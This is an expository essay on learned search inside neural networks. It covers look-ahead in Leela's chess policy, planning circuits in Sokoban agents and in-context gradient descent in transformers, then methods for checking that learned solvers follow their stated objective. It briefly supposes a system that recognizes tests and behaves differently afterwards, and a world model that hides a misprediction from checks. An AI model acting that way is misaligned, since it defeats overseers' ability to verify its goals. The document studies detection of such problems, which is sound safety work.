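The chess engine Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search and plays the move that the search has visited most often. Its network outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which guides which moves the search explores first, and the value predicts the result of the game. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the tree search and studied the policy alone. With one pass through the network's 15 layers, the policy reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

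That pass might work out future moves, or it might only recognize promising patterns on the current board. Jenner and colleagues count it as look-ahead if the network represents the moves that will follow the best move and those representations affect its choice. In one of their puzzles, White's first move gives up a knight on the square g6, which is good only because it leads to checkmate. Black's only reply, counted as the second move, is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4 with the third move.

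The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could interfere with h4 alone. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the numbers for one square from the second run into the first, a technique called activation patching. If this sharply lowered the probability of the correct move, the network's answer depended on the information stored for that square. They chose alterations that changed Leela's answer but hardly affected a weaker network, and they kept only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network did not. Both choices were meant to exclude simple pattern recognition. About 22,500 of the 900,000 puzzles remained.

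In layer 10, patching the third move's destination reduced the log-odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 unrelated squares reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting that one attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a probe, a small model that reads a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

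These results concern a single line of play in unusually difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search.

### Longer lines, parallel lines and caution

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found effects of the same kind for the fifth move and weak ones for the seventh, which seems to be near the network's limit. Cruz also examined 609 positions in which the network was almost evenly split between two good moves. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This is consistent with the network weighing the two lines against each other, though Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The mechanism also varied with the type of position, with the head in layer 12 mattering most when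 the line ended in checkmate and a different head being more active otherwise.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues broke down the computation of a newer Leela network into features, small units that each respond to something specific, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each position, they compared the 100 features that most influenced the network's top-ranked move with the 100 that most influenced its second-ranked move. On average, only 7% of all the features in the two sets were in both. The network seems to assess its candidate moves largely in parallel.

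Lin and colleagues also studied a position in which a queen move, supported by a bishop, gives immediate checkmate. Features in layers 1, 7 and 8 all represented the bishop's cover of the queen's destination square. Cutting the bishop's contribution to these three features lowered the queen move's probability only from 28.8% to 23.4%. The network gave its highest probability, 35.8%, to a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues suppressed a feature that registers one of White's own pawns and has no obvious connection with the checkmate, the queen move's probability rose to 90.6%. The calculation was therefore spread over several layers and mixed with features that had little to do with it.

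In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examine how often such considerations prevail. They read off the move the network would choose if all the layers after a given one contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The same filters yielded 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

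The network still looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles, and cutting the connection in layer 12 still made the correct move less likely. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured cautious moves. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

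### What Leela's training rewards

Whether this counts against Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion depends on how training uses the tree search. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the policy learns to match the share of visits each move received in a search. The version Jenner and colleagues studied learned from an earlier model's searches. In both cases, training compares the network's guess, made without search, with what a search found.

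Suppose two moves look equally good at first, but the search finds a forced checkmate after one of them and gives it 93% of the visits. A network that relies on first appearances assigns 50% to each move and has a loss of 0.69. A network that detects the checkmate can match the 93%, which reduces the loss to 0.25. Even with search built in, the network is still trained to predict the search's result, and one way to do this is to look ahead. In the toy calculation, the h bits from the built-in search improve the engine's play but do not enter the network's loss.

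The suggestion applies more naturally to a network that is scored during training after the search has run. Such a network gains nothing by finding a checkmate that the search would find anyway. One could test this by training two copies of a network, one scored before the search and the other after it, and comparing them with patching and probes. The Leela studies refute the strong claim that a network used with hard-coded search will have no look-ahead of its own, but none of them made this comparison, so they leave open whether built-in search reduces how much look-ahead a network learns.

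Scoring after the search would probably not remove the incentive for a chess network to learn its own search, because a search of any practical length leaves most of the game unexplored. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a new network design that played better without search and also made the full Leela engine stronger, so improving the network was still useful when search was built in. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine recovers the forgotten puzzles if it searches for long enough, but that this takes longer because the final layer favors cautious moves.

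### Planning in Sokoban agents

Researchers have also used Sokoban to study agents with no built-in planner. In this game, the player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one stands on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a type of agent for this game that learns only from rewards. It has no explicit model of the game and no search procedure, but its three layers run three times before every step. It solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first step.

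Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such an agent plans. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained one probe to predict, from the activations at each square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. A second probe predicted the agent's own path. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the predictions became steadily more accurate. In some levels, a short route appeared in the predictions, reached an obstacle and was replaced by a longer one.

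To test whether the agent acts on these plans, they built 200 levels where it could walk a short or a long path, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then edited its activations to erase the short option and add the first step of the long one. The table shows how often the agent took the long option and solved the level, both with these edits and with edits of the same size in random directions.

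| Layer edited | Long path, plan edit | Long path, random edit | Long box route, plan edit | Long box route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied greatly in their effect, but the plan edits were consistently more successful on these simple levels made for the test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their edits to a box's planned direction worked 49% of the time, or 83% counting any change of direction that did not ruin the level.

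Taufeeque and colleagues also found that six extra thinking steps at the start of a level raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, mostly because it no longer pushed the first box too early. The agent had also learned to gain time by itself. Early in a level, it often walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The accuracy of its plan rose by 0.96 points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 points at comparable other times. With the six extra thinking steps, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

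Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Some of its internal grids, or channels, each stand for a direction. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Small patterns of weights, applied at every square, extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles contribute negative numbers, which the same weights pass back along a blocked route. This removes the route's last few steps and lets an alternative emerge. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

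Two tests support this account. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold routes reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this search. Bush and colleagues say that it strongly resembles a search from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reserved the word for a process that generates several plans, evaluates the predicted outcome of each and selects the best. They found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense. The later work found that routes compete, but the strength of their activations decides which one wins. This is quite different from the explicitly represented objective in Hubinger and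 colleagues' definition of an optimizer. The closest thing to a goal in the network is the set of target squares from which routes grow backwards.

A direct comparison between Leela's chess network and the Sokoban agent can't show how much built-in search reduces learned planning. The games are too different, the networks have different architectures, and Leela's network learned from search results while the Sokoban agent learned from rewards.

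### Transformers that learn gradient descent

An earlier line of work gives a better comparison, because it includes networks with and without a built-in solver for the same task. Language models can learn a pattern from examples in their prompt without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that training had installed a form of gradient descent in the forward pass. They tested this on small transformers trained to continue artificial sequences. In the simplest task, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. The matrix was different for every sequence, so the network had to infer it from the earlier vectors.

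With single numbers and no noise, such a sequence might begin 1, 2, 4. If each number is Φ times the one before, the squared error on the two known transitions is

½(2 − Φ)² + ½(4 − 2Φ)².

At Φ = 0 the slope is −10. One gradient step of size 0.2 therefore gives Φ = 2, and the predicted next number is 8. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of linear attention can carry out this kind of step if each token also contains the one before it. When they trained single-layer networks on tokens in that form, the learned weights matched the construction in the proof almost exactly.

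A step size fixed in training doesn't suit every sequence. For 2, 4, 8 the slope at zero is −40, so the same step gives Φ = 8 and a prediction of 64 instead of 16. Preconditioning fixes this by rescaling the step for each sequence. The squares of the inputs add up to 5 in the first sequence and 20 in the second, and dividing the size of each slope by the matching sum gives Φ = 2 both times. For vectors, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix, with a small regularizing term added before inverting. Several layers of linear attention can approximate the result, and each layer brings it closer.

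The algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues constructed for deeper networks therefore uses its layers to improve the preconditioning and then takes one gradient step. Six rounds of it predicted almost exactly as well as a trained network with six layers of linear attention, even though they had tuned it for accuracy and not to imitate the network. When they probed the trained network, both the rescaled input and the correct next vector became easier to read from layer to layer. This suggested that the network does not separate the two phases, and they describe it as a hybrid that reduces the error while improving the preconditioning.

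The same signs appeared in standard transformers with softmax attention and up to seven layers. The first layer had learned to join each token to its predecessor, which gives the later layers input-output pairs to fit. The evidence for these deeper networks is less direct than for a single layer, because two methods can be equally accurate without performing the same steps, and a probe shows only that some information is present.

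Von Oswald and colleagues also built a layer, the forerunner of MesaNet, that solves the least-squares problem exactly. A network with one ordinary attention layer followed by this layer predicted better than any of the others, including the seven-layer transformers. It still learned to pair up neighbouring tokens, but it did not need several layers of learned descent. This is the best evidence that a built-in solver can replace a learned one. The solver completes the task exactly, and training scores the output after the solver has run, neither of which is true of Leela. The experiment does not show whether a deeper network would have learned some descent anyway, because the two-layer model had no additional layers in which to learn it.

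Language models may not learn from examples in this way. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) responded to a series of papers that had linked in-context learning to gradient descent. The networks in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments were given only sequences in which fitting a simple model is close to the best possible strategy. Text is far more varied, and a language model can respond to examples in other ways. It may recognize a task it already knows from training, or find an earlier passage similar to the current one and repeat what came next.

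Researchers have identified a two-layer circuit, called an induction head, that carries out the second method. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge strong evidence that the first part of this circuit appears in language models at the same time as their in-context learning improves. They interpret this part as the pairing step of a learned optimizer, but it is equally the first step of looking up and copying. They could tell the two apart on their artificial tasks because copying from similar cases got worse as the vectors became longer, while least squares hardly got worse. No test this clear is available for ordinary text.

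*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea to classification, proposing that transformers may learn to classify examples by kernel gradient descent, a variant that uses a measure of similarity between examples. If so, gradient descent would be a plausible description of how transformers solve a wider range of problems, but this would not establish how a large language model handles a prompt.

### Whether training favours inner search

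There is also a general argument that gradient descent does not select for inner search. It adjusts a network with a fixed number of parameters, so storing thousands of heuristics does not make the network larger as long as they fit. People usually expect search because one short procedure can replace a long list of memorized responses, but gradient descent does not select for short programs. Millidge's point about the fixed length of a forward pass also counts against search. With about 30 legal moves per turn, a complete look-ahead of three moves in chess covers 27,000 positions, which a network with 15 layers cannot go through one after another.

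Another obstacle to learning search is that training improves a network gradually. A partly learned heuristic for recognizing a trapped queen already helps a little, but half of a search procedure might not help at all, in which case training would have no gradient to follow towards the complete one.

The Sokoban agent suggests how training can get past this. A rule that extends a route by one square is already useful when a box is two squares from its target. Because the agent's architecture applies the same weights repeatedly, it can turn this rule into a planner. Bush and colleagues followed the agent through its first 50 million training steps and found that as the probes decoded its plans more accurately, it also benefited more from extra thinking time. Repetition may not be essential, because they also report signs of planning in an agent without recurrence.

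So the argument about limited computation is more useful for predicting what learned search looks like than for ruling it out. The Leela network doesn't have enough computation for a full search, and the search researchers found in it is selective. It follows a few promising lines, uses different heads for different kinds of position, and spreads the work over many layers. Shallow heuristics must do most of the selecting, since the network never considers most lines.

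A search of this kind has some safety advantages, because it is probably weaker than a deliberate one and other parts of the network can overrule it. The disadvantage is that there is no search module an engineer could inspect or remove. Sandmann and colleagues also conclude from the forgotten puzzles that finding an algorithm inside a network does not show that the output will follow it, and that a wrong answer does not prove the network is unable to find the right one. A modest change to one layer was enough to bring out solutions that the network had computed but not played.

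### Search that serves the task and search that departs from it

A network can search internally and still pursue the objective its designers intended. The danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe also requires an internal objective that differs from the intended one, and most of these experiments could not have detected such a difference. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves and looked for traces of the winning line, so any look-ahead they found necessarily served the task. Cruz started from the same kind of puzzle. The feature analysis by Lin and colleagues does not depend on a known solution, but it traces how the network arrives at a move and was not designed to identify a goal.

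Sandmann and colleagues did find a departure from the training objective. When they ran Leela's own tree search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93% of its visits to the correct move, so if these positions had come up in training, the target would have been the solution. The departure came from a general preference for caution, a heuristic that presumably works well in ordinary games. The network's internal look-ahead pointed to the right move and this heuristic led the network away from it, whereas the usual worry about mesa-optimizers is that the internal search itself will lead a network away from its training objective.

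The Sokoban probes are a more promising way to find a misdirected search, because they read the agent's future moves whatever the purpose of those moves. But the researchers used levels in which the only evident goal was to solve the puzzle. A test for a different goal would have to separate the candidate goals, as the maze with the blue door and the red objects does. Suppose that every target in training lay next to a wall. One could then put a target in the open and see whether the planned routes end there or at the nearest wall. If they ended at the wall, the probes would reveal the wrong goal before the agent had pushed a box.

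Von Oswald and colleagues' experiments contain a harmless departure of this kind. After training transformers to continue sequences, they tested them on prompts that alternated between inputs and answers, such as 1, 2, 3, 6, where each answer is twice its input. The network should fit the pairs 1→2 and 3→6. But its first layer had learned to join every token to its predecessor, so the network also fits 2→3, which joins an answer to the next, unrelated input. Least squares on all three pairs gives a factor of 26/14, or about 1.86, instead of 2.

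With n examples, the prompt contains n − 1 of these false pairs. They made the predictions worse than those of ordinary regression, and at the start of a prompt, additional examples could increase the error. The inner optimizer was still working properly, but its objective no longer matched the task as it had in training. Von Oswald and colleagues could diagnose this because they knew which objective to look for and could write it down. They then improved the results by tuning the prompt.

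## Checks that hold a learned solver to its stated objective

Designers can use a written rule to select which of a network's proposed moves the solver makes, so they don't always need to know what the network is optimizing. The rule can then determine where the solver ends up, while the network affects how quickly it gets there.

### The acceptance rule

The general form of the Metropolis-Hastings test is a rule of this kind. The simple version for the thermometer assumed that steps up and down were equally likely, but a trained network usually favours some directions. Let p be the target distribution and q(x′ | x) the probability that the network proposes x′ from x. The chain accepts the move with probability

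min(1, p(x′)q(x | x′) / (p(x)q(x′ | x))),

and otherwise stays where it is.

Suppose the target gives state A a probability of 0.8 and state B 0.2. A network has learned to propose a move from A to B with probability 0.9 and from B to A with probability 0.1. If the chain makes every proposed move, it spends only a tenth of its time in A. Under the Metropolis-Hastings rule, it accepts a move from A to B with probability (0.2 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.9) = 1/36 and accepts every move from B to A. Once the chain is in A 80% of the time, 2% of all steps go in each direction, so the long-run share of A is 0.8 even though the network's proposals favor B.

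The network still affects early answers. A chain that starts in B has only a 0.39 chance of being in A after 5 steps, and a 0.74 chance after 20. If the network never proposed A from B, the rule would also reject every move from A to B, and the chain would always stay where it started.

Designers can limit this influence by generating some of the proposals without the network. Suppose that 15% of the proposals come from a fair coin toss between A and B. The chain then moves from B to A with probability at least 0.075 per step, whatever a fixed network does, so the chance of being in A after 20 steps is at least 0.69. But in a large space, a random draw rarely produces a useful proposal, and the guaranteed speed may be too low to help.

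### Learned samplers

*Generalizing Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Neural Networks* (Levy, Hoffman and Sohl-Dickstein, 2017) applied the acceptance rule to a learned version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The standard method treats the current answer as the position of a particle on the energy surface. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion for several steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position. The learned version uses neural networks to rescale and shift the particle's position and momentum during the simulation. It allows only reversible changes whose effect on volume is easy to calculate, because the acceptance rule requires both properties.

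On a strongly correlated two-dimensional bell curve, the learned sampler's output was equivalent to about 106 times as many independent samples as the standard method's. On a mixture of two bell curves about 12 standard deviations apart, the learned sampler moved between both curves, while the standard method stayed in one.

The networks' training objective rewarded long accepted jumps rather than a match to the target distribution. Levy and colleagues warn that a sampler can score well on this objective while barely moving in some regions, so they added a term that heavily penalizes states from which the sampler can't get far. The acceptance rule would have kept the long-run distribution correct even without that term, but the sampler could have taken longer to reach it.

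Recent work applies the rule to more flexible networks. A diffusion sampler adds noise to an answer until separate regions blur together, then uses a network to remove the noise. The probability of ending at a particular point is hard to calculate, so *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) applies the rule to the whole path instead. An inaccurate network causes more rejections but doesn't change the target. The paper also shows that without the rule, learned diffusion samplers can give separate regions the wrong weights.

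*Neural Transport Nested Sampling* (Yallup and Handley, 2026) uses a learned direction of movement to sample arrangements of interacting particles. The method confines a population of samples to lower and lower energies, and Yallup and Handley prove that each learned move preserves the correct distribution at its stage, regardless of the network's quality. For clusters of 55 particles, errors in energy and in the distances between particles were less than a tenth of those of the strongest earlier neural samplers. But the algorithm makes a limited number of moves at each stage, so the proof doesn't guarantee that any particular run is accurate.

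How much a network helps can also change during a run. Sasli, Karnesis and colleagues (2026) studied problems where the number of components in a signal is unknown, in *Learned proposals in trans-dimensional inference are optimal at equilibrium, not during assembly*. Their network proposes new components that resemble those already in the chain, which is unhelpful early on, when the fit still lacks other components. After 400 steps, the typical fit had two or three components with the network and four or five with proposals based on the unexplained part of the data. Later the network was better. In a gravitational-wave test with a limit of 72,000 steps, the chain met a preset stopping rule in 6 of 10 runs with the network and in 1 of 10 without it.

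The target is the same for any network, so Sasli and colleagues say the network needs no validation. But their results show that the choice of proposal can decide whether a run finishes in time. They also retrain the network as the chain runs, whereas the basic proof assumes fixed proposals. They note that the changes diminish as the training history grows, and they draw 15% of proposals from the prior so that the chain can always reach every region.

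Not all learned samplers use a correction such as Metropolis-Hastings. *MetaDNS* (2026) describes three levels of assurance: exact sampling with such a correction, an approximation with bounded error, and empirical validation. Its own sampler relies on empirical validation. *MetaDNS* reweights the network's samples and compares the results with those of conventional methods. This comparison is possible only where a conventional method already works.

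### Regions that the chain never visits

The rule can't correct for a region the chain has not reached. Gabrié (2026), in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, points out that a sampler must find the likely regions, as an optimizer does, and also get their relative weights right. Methods that take small steps can stay in one region for an extremely long time. Simulations of protein folding, for example, get trapped in half-folded shapes.

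A network that proposes distant jumps can avoid this problem only if it proposes all the important regions. Suppose a network ignores the current state and proposes B once in 1,000 times, while the target is still 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A chain in A stays there for about 1,000 steps before it moves to B, where it rejects nearly every proposal to leave and so stays for about 250 steps. These times give the correct long-run shares, but a run of 500 steps that starts in A has a 61% chance of never seeing B. In such a run the chain accepts every proposal, so the acceptance rate does not reveal that the run has missed a fifth of the target.

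*Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021) describes the same long streaks of rejections in simulations of physical fields on a grid, and warns that the network's own samples cannot reveal a missing region. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023) reports that the problem tends to get worse as the grid gets larger. *On Sampling with Approximate Transport Maps* (2023) compares ways of using a network that had missed one region. Samplers that used the network's outputs as proposals sometimes found the region anyway, while samplers that took small steps in its input space never did.

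A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that a sampler is working. Qian (2026) showed this in *Neural Non-Equilibrium Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Corrected Boltzmann Sampling*, using a model of signs on a grid with two equally likely groups of states. Changing how often the sampler proposed to flip every sign at once left the acceptance rate at about 0.955, but the probability that a step crossed from the first group to the second rose from 0.035 to 0.140. By Qian's formula, one step then removes about 56% of an initial imbalance between the groups, up from 14%. This test used no trained network, but the acceptance rate of a learned sampler would be just as easy to misread.

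### Safeguards for learned optimizers

A safeguard for optimization can combine a learned step with a standard one. In *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization* (Heaton, Chen and colleagues, 2020), the solver tests each learned suggestion by calculating how far a standard step would move it. This distance, the residual, is zero at a solution. If the residual is small enough compared with earlier progress, the solver accepts the suggestion. Otherwise it discards the suggestion and takes a standard step from its current position.

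On the thermometer energy, the standard step with a step size of 0.25 is θ ← 0.5θ + 0.5. The residual is the distance this step would move a guess, which is 0.5 at θ = 0. With a required improvement of 1%, a suggestion therefore passes if its residual is at most 0.495. A suggestion of 5 has a residual of 2 and fails, so the solver takes the standard step to 0.5. A suggestion of 1.2 has a residual of 0.1 and passes, which brings the solver closer to the answer than the standard step would.

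The test doesn't require every step to improve the answer, because a good learned method's answers sometimes get worse for a few steps before they get better. Heaton and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the guarded solver approaches the set of solutions of a convex problem. In such a problem, every local minimum is also a global minimum, though many answers may be equally good.

The tests covered sparse coding and related problems. On data like the training data, most of the learned methods reduced computation by orders of magnitude. When one method was run on signals with larger non-zero entries, and twice as many of them, it diverged without the safeguard but converged with it, using the standard step only at iterations 2, 7 and 12. On a least-squares problem with non-negative variables, the safeguard was never triggered, even on unfamiliar data.

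The guarantee concerns the end of the run and doesn't ensure fast progress. In one version of the test, a network that reduced the residual by exactly 1% at each step would always pass, even if a standard step would have halved it. The theorem also doesn't specify which solution the solver approaches if there are several. If the warehouse cart's cost is the same for every speed between 1 and 2 metres per second, the network can still determine the speed within that range.

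Simpler safeguards monitor the objective's value. Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, use the loss to decide when to switch from a learned optimizer to a conventional one such as stochastic gradient descent. Learned optimizers often start faster and then stall, while the conventional method keeps improving. The method in *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) learns only the step sizes, which end up well above the classical safe range. If the objective rises by more than a set factor in one iteration, the solver returns to a safe step size for the rest of the run. On the thermometer energy, a step size of 1.5 would raise the energy from 2 to 5 in one iteration, so a limit of twofold growth would trigger the return to a safe step size.

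### Certificates for individual answers

A certificate bounds the error of an answer regardless of how the solver found it. For the thermometer energy, the curvature is 2 everywhere, so the distance from a guess to the minimum is half the size of the slope there. At a guess of 1.3 the slope is 0.6, so the guess is off by exactly 0.3.

Problems with constraints often have a duality gap that serves the same purpose. Suppose the designers require θ ≤ 0.5 in the thermometer problem. The energy can be written as (θ − 1)² + 1. For any number λ ≥ 0, the minimum over all θ of

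(θ − 1)² + 1 + λ(θ − 0.5)

is a lower bound on the best allowed energy, because the last term is never positive when θ satisfies the constraint. This minimum works out to 1 + 0.5λ − 0.25λ². If a network suggests θ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, the energy at its answer is 1.36 and the lower bound is 1.24. The answer is therefore at most 0.12 worse than the best one, which in fact has an energy of 1.25. A poor choice of λ can't make a bad answer look good. With λ = 0, for example, the bound falls to 1 and the gap widens to 0.36.

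This is stronger than a guarantee on average over many problems, such as the one Hadou and Ribeiro proved for their unrolled networks, because it applies to the problem at hand, even if the training data contained nothing like it. But the proposed answer must satisfy the constraints, and the lower bound must be computable. For a learned energy with many local minima, computing the bound may be as hard as solving the original problem, and even the best answer can have a large gap.

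The ELBO gives variational inference a one-sided certificate because it is never above log p(x). Averaging log p(θ, x) − log q(θ) under the true posterior instead of under q gives an upper bound, equal to log p(x) plus a KL divergence. For the thermometer with q = N(1, 1), the two bounds are −2.42 and −2.17, and the true value is −2.27. But the upper bound requires fair samples from the posterior, which are usually what the solver is supposed to provide. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* recommends a similar pair of estimators that bound the free energy, the physics counterpart of −log p(x).

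A certificate covers only the problem it is computed for. MesaNet's stopping rule, for example, checks the solution to the least-squares problem inside each layer, not the quality of the text.

A certificate also does not test whether the objective it is given is the right one. In the earlier example of a learned cost with a false dip, a perfect certificate for a = 4 would confirm that no action has a lower learned cost, even though that action's true cost is 9.

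### Starting elsewhere and running longer

When no certificate is available, designers can run the solver from several starting states and compare the answers. Anil and colleagues scored this agreement by measuring how closely a network's final states point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. They then searched for starting states that would make the answers differ. The table gives the results for mazes of 13 by 13 squares and strings of 64 bits, both larger than the training examples.

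| Task and model | Score | Accuracy | Score from hostile starts | Accuracy from hostile starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path-dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path-independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Strings, path-dependent | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Strings, path-independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The path-dependent maze network would have looked fairly good in an ordinary accuracy test. A user can also use the score to pick out doubtful individual answers without knowing the right ones, because on the bit strings a high score usually went with a correct answer.

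Runs can agree on an answer without converging. One of Anil and colleagues' maze networks entered a repeating cycle instead of settling on a fixed state. A different solver produced a different cycle, but accuracy was at least 99.97% with both. Agreement also doesn't show that the answer is good. Iterating the map 0.5z + 50 leads to 100 from every starting point, even if the designers wanted a different answer. A few starts can also miss a second answer. If 5% of starting points lead to it, ten random starts will all miss it about 60% of the time.

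Running the solver for longer is a similar test. If the answer satisfies the stated objective, more steps should hardly change it. An energy fitted to a two-step solver fails this test at the third step. A sampler's individual answers keep changing, so the test has to compare distributions. As part of their stopping rule, Sasli and colleagues required the distributions over the number of components in the first and second halves of each run to differ by less than 0.02. They found that random variation alone typically produced a difference of about 0.06 after 24,000 steps, so no sampler could be expected to pass at that length.

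A long run can also pass the check without having converged. In the example with the rare proposals, if a run never left A, its two halves would agree exactly. Sasli and colleagues therefore treat their rule as a way to compare samplers, and say that "no diagnostic can certify convergence" of a chain.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulated data with known true values can show whether a sampler's posteriors are correct, not just consistent across repeated runs. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced a general procedure for this test. The procedure draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, and runs the inference method on the data. If the method is correct, then over many repetitions the true value should fall at each rank among the posterior draws about equally often.

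For the thermometer, suppose a network outputs the correct centre but a variance of 1/8 instead of 1/2. Its 90% intervals would contain the true deviation only about 59% of the time, and the true values would fall too often at the lowest and highest ranks. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) notes that fitting a model many times takes a lot of computation. With an amortized network, it takes much less.

Some serious errors can pass this check. A network that ignored the thermometer and always returned the prior, N(0, 1), would produce even ranks, because the true values and the draws would come from the same distribution. Ranking the squared gap between the reading and the deviation exposes the error, because that gap averages 1 for the true values but 3 for the network's draws. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of quantity affects which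 errors the check can detect.

The procedure also averages over data that the prior makes likely. Fewer than one simulated thermometer reading in a trillion is as high as 10, so the results don't show whether the network would answer such a reading correctly. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by testing the inference conditional on the observed data. After a reading of 10, one would draw deviations from the reported posterior, simulate a second reading from each, and check whether inference from both readings recovers the deviations at the right rate. A method that consistently used the wrong prior would pass this version but fail the original, so it makes sense to use both.

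Neither version tests the model itself, because both simulate data from it. If the real thermometer hangs in the sun but the model omits the sun's effect, the simulated readings will omit it too, and an inference method that ignores the sun will pass.

### Replacing the objective

Another test is to predict how the behaviour should change under a different stated objective, then change the objective and check the prediction. If the target in the two-state example changes to 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, the chain with the acceptance rule moves to a long-run share of 0.3 for A. Without the rule, the share stays at 0.1, because the target never influenced it.

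The size of the change also shows how much the answer depends on the objective. The two-step solver with the learned energy (θ − 4/3)² outputs 1. Shifting the energy right by 1 should move a converged solver's answer by 1, but it moves this solver's answer by only 0.75, to 1.75. The objective therefore determines three quarters of the answer, and the starting guess determines the rest. With ten steps, the answer would move by 0.999.

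A warehouse cart that runs on a policy network alone would quickly fail the test. If someone raised the penalty for passing near a worker, the cart would drive exactly as before until it was retrained. An engineer could also look for preferences that the objective doesn't contain by giving every route the same score. If the cart kept choosing routes that block a particular door, the preference would have to come from the starting point, how the solver breaks ties or a learned component.

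Passing such a test shows that the behaviour depends on the objective in the situations tested. A system that recognized tests could follow every replacement and act differently afterwards. The test can also miss an optimizer inside the objective. Suppose the cart's world model contains an optimizer and, on certain routes, predicts that no worker is nearby when one is. Raising the penalty from 5 to 50 would change the cart's plans wherever the model predicts a worker, as the engineer expects. It would change nothing on the mispredicted routes, because the predicted number of violations there is zero. The acceptance rule and the duality gap would not detect this error either, since the planner is choosing the plan with the lowest stated cost. To find it, engineers would have to compare the model's predictions with what happens on those routes, or look inside the model with probes like those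 that revealed the Sokoban agent's plans.
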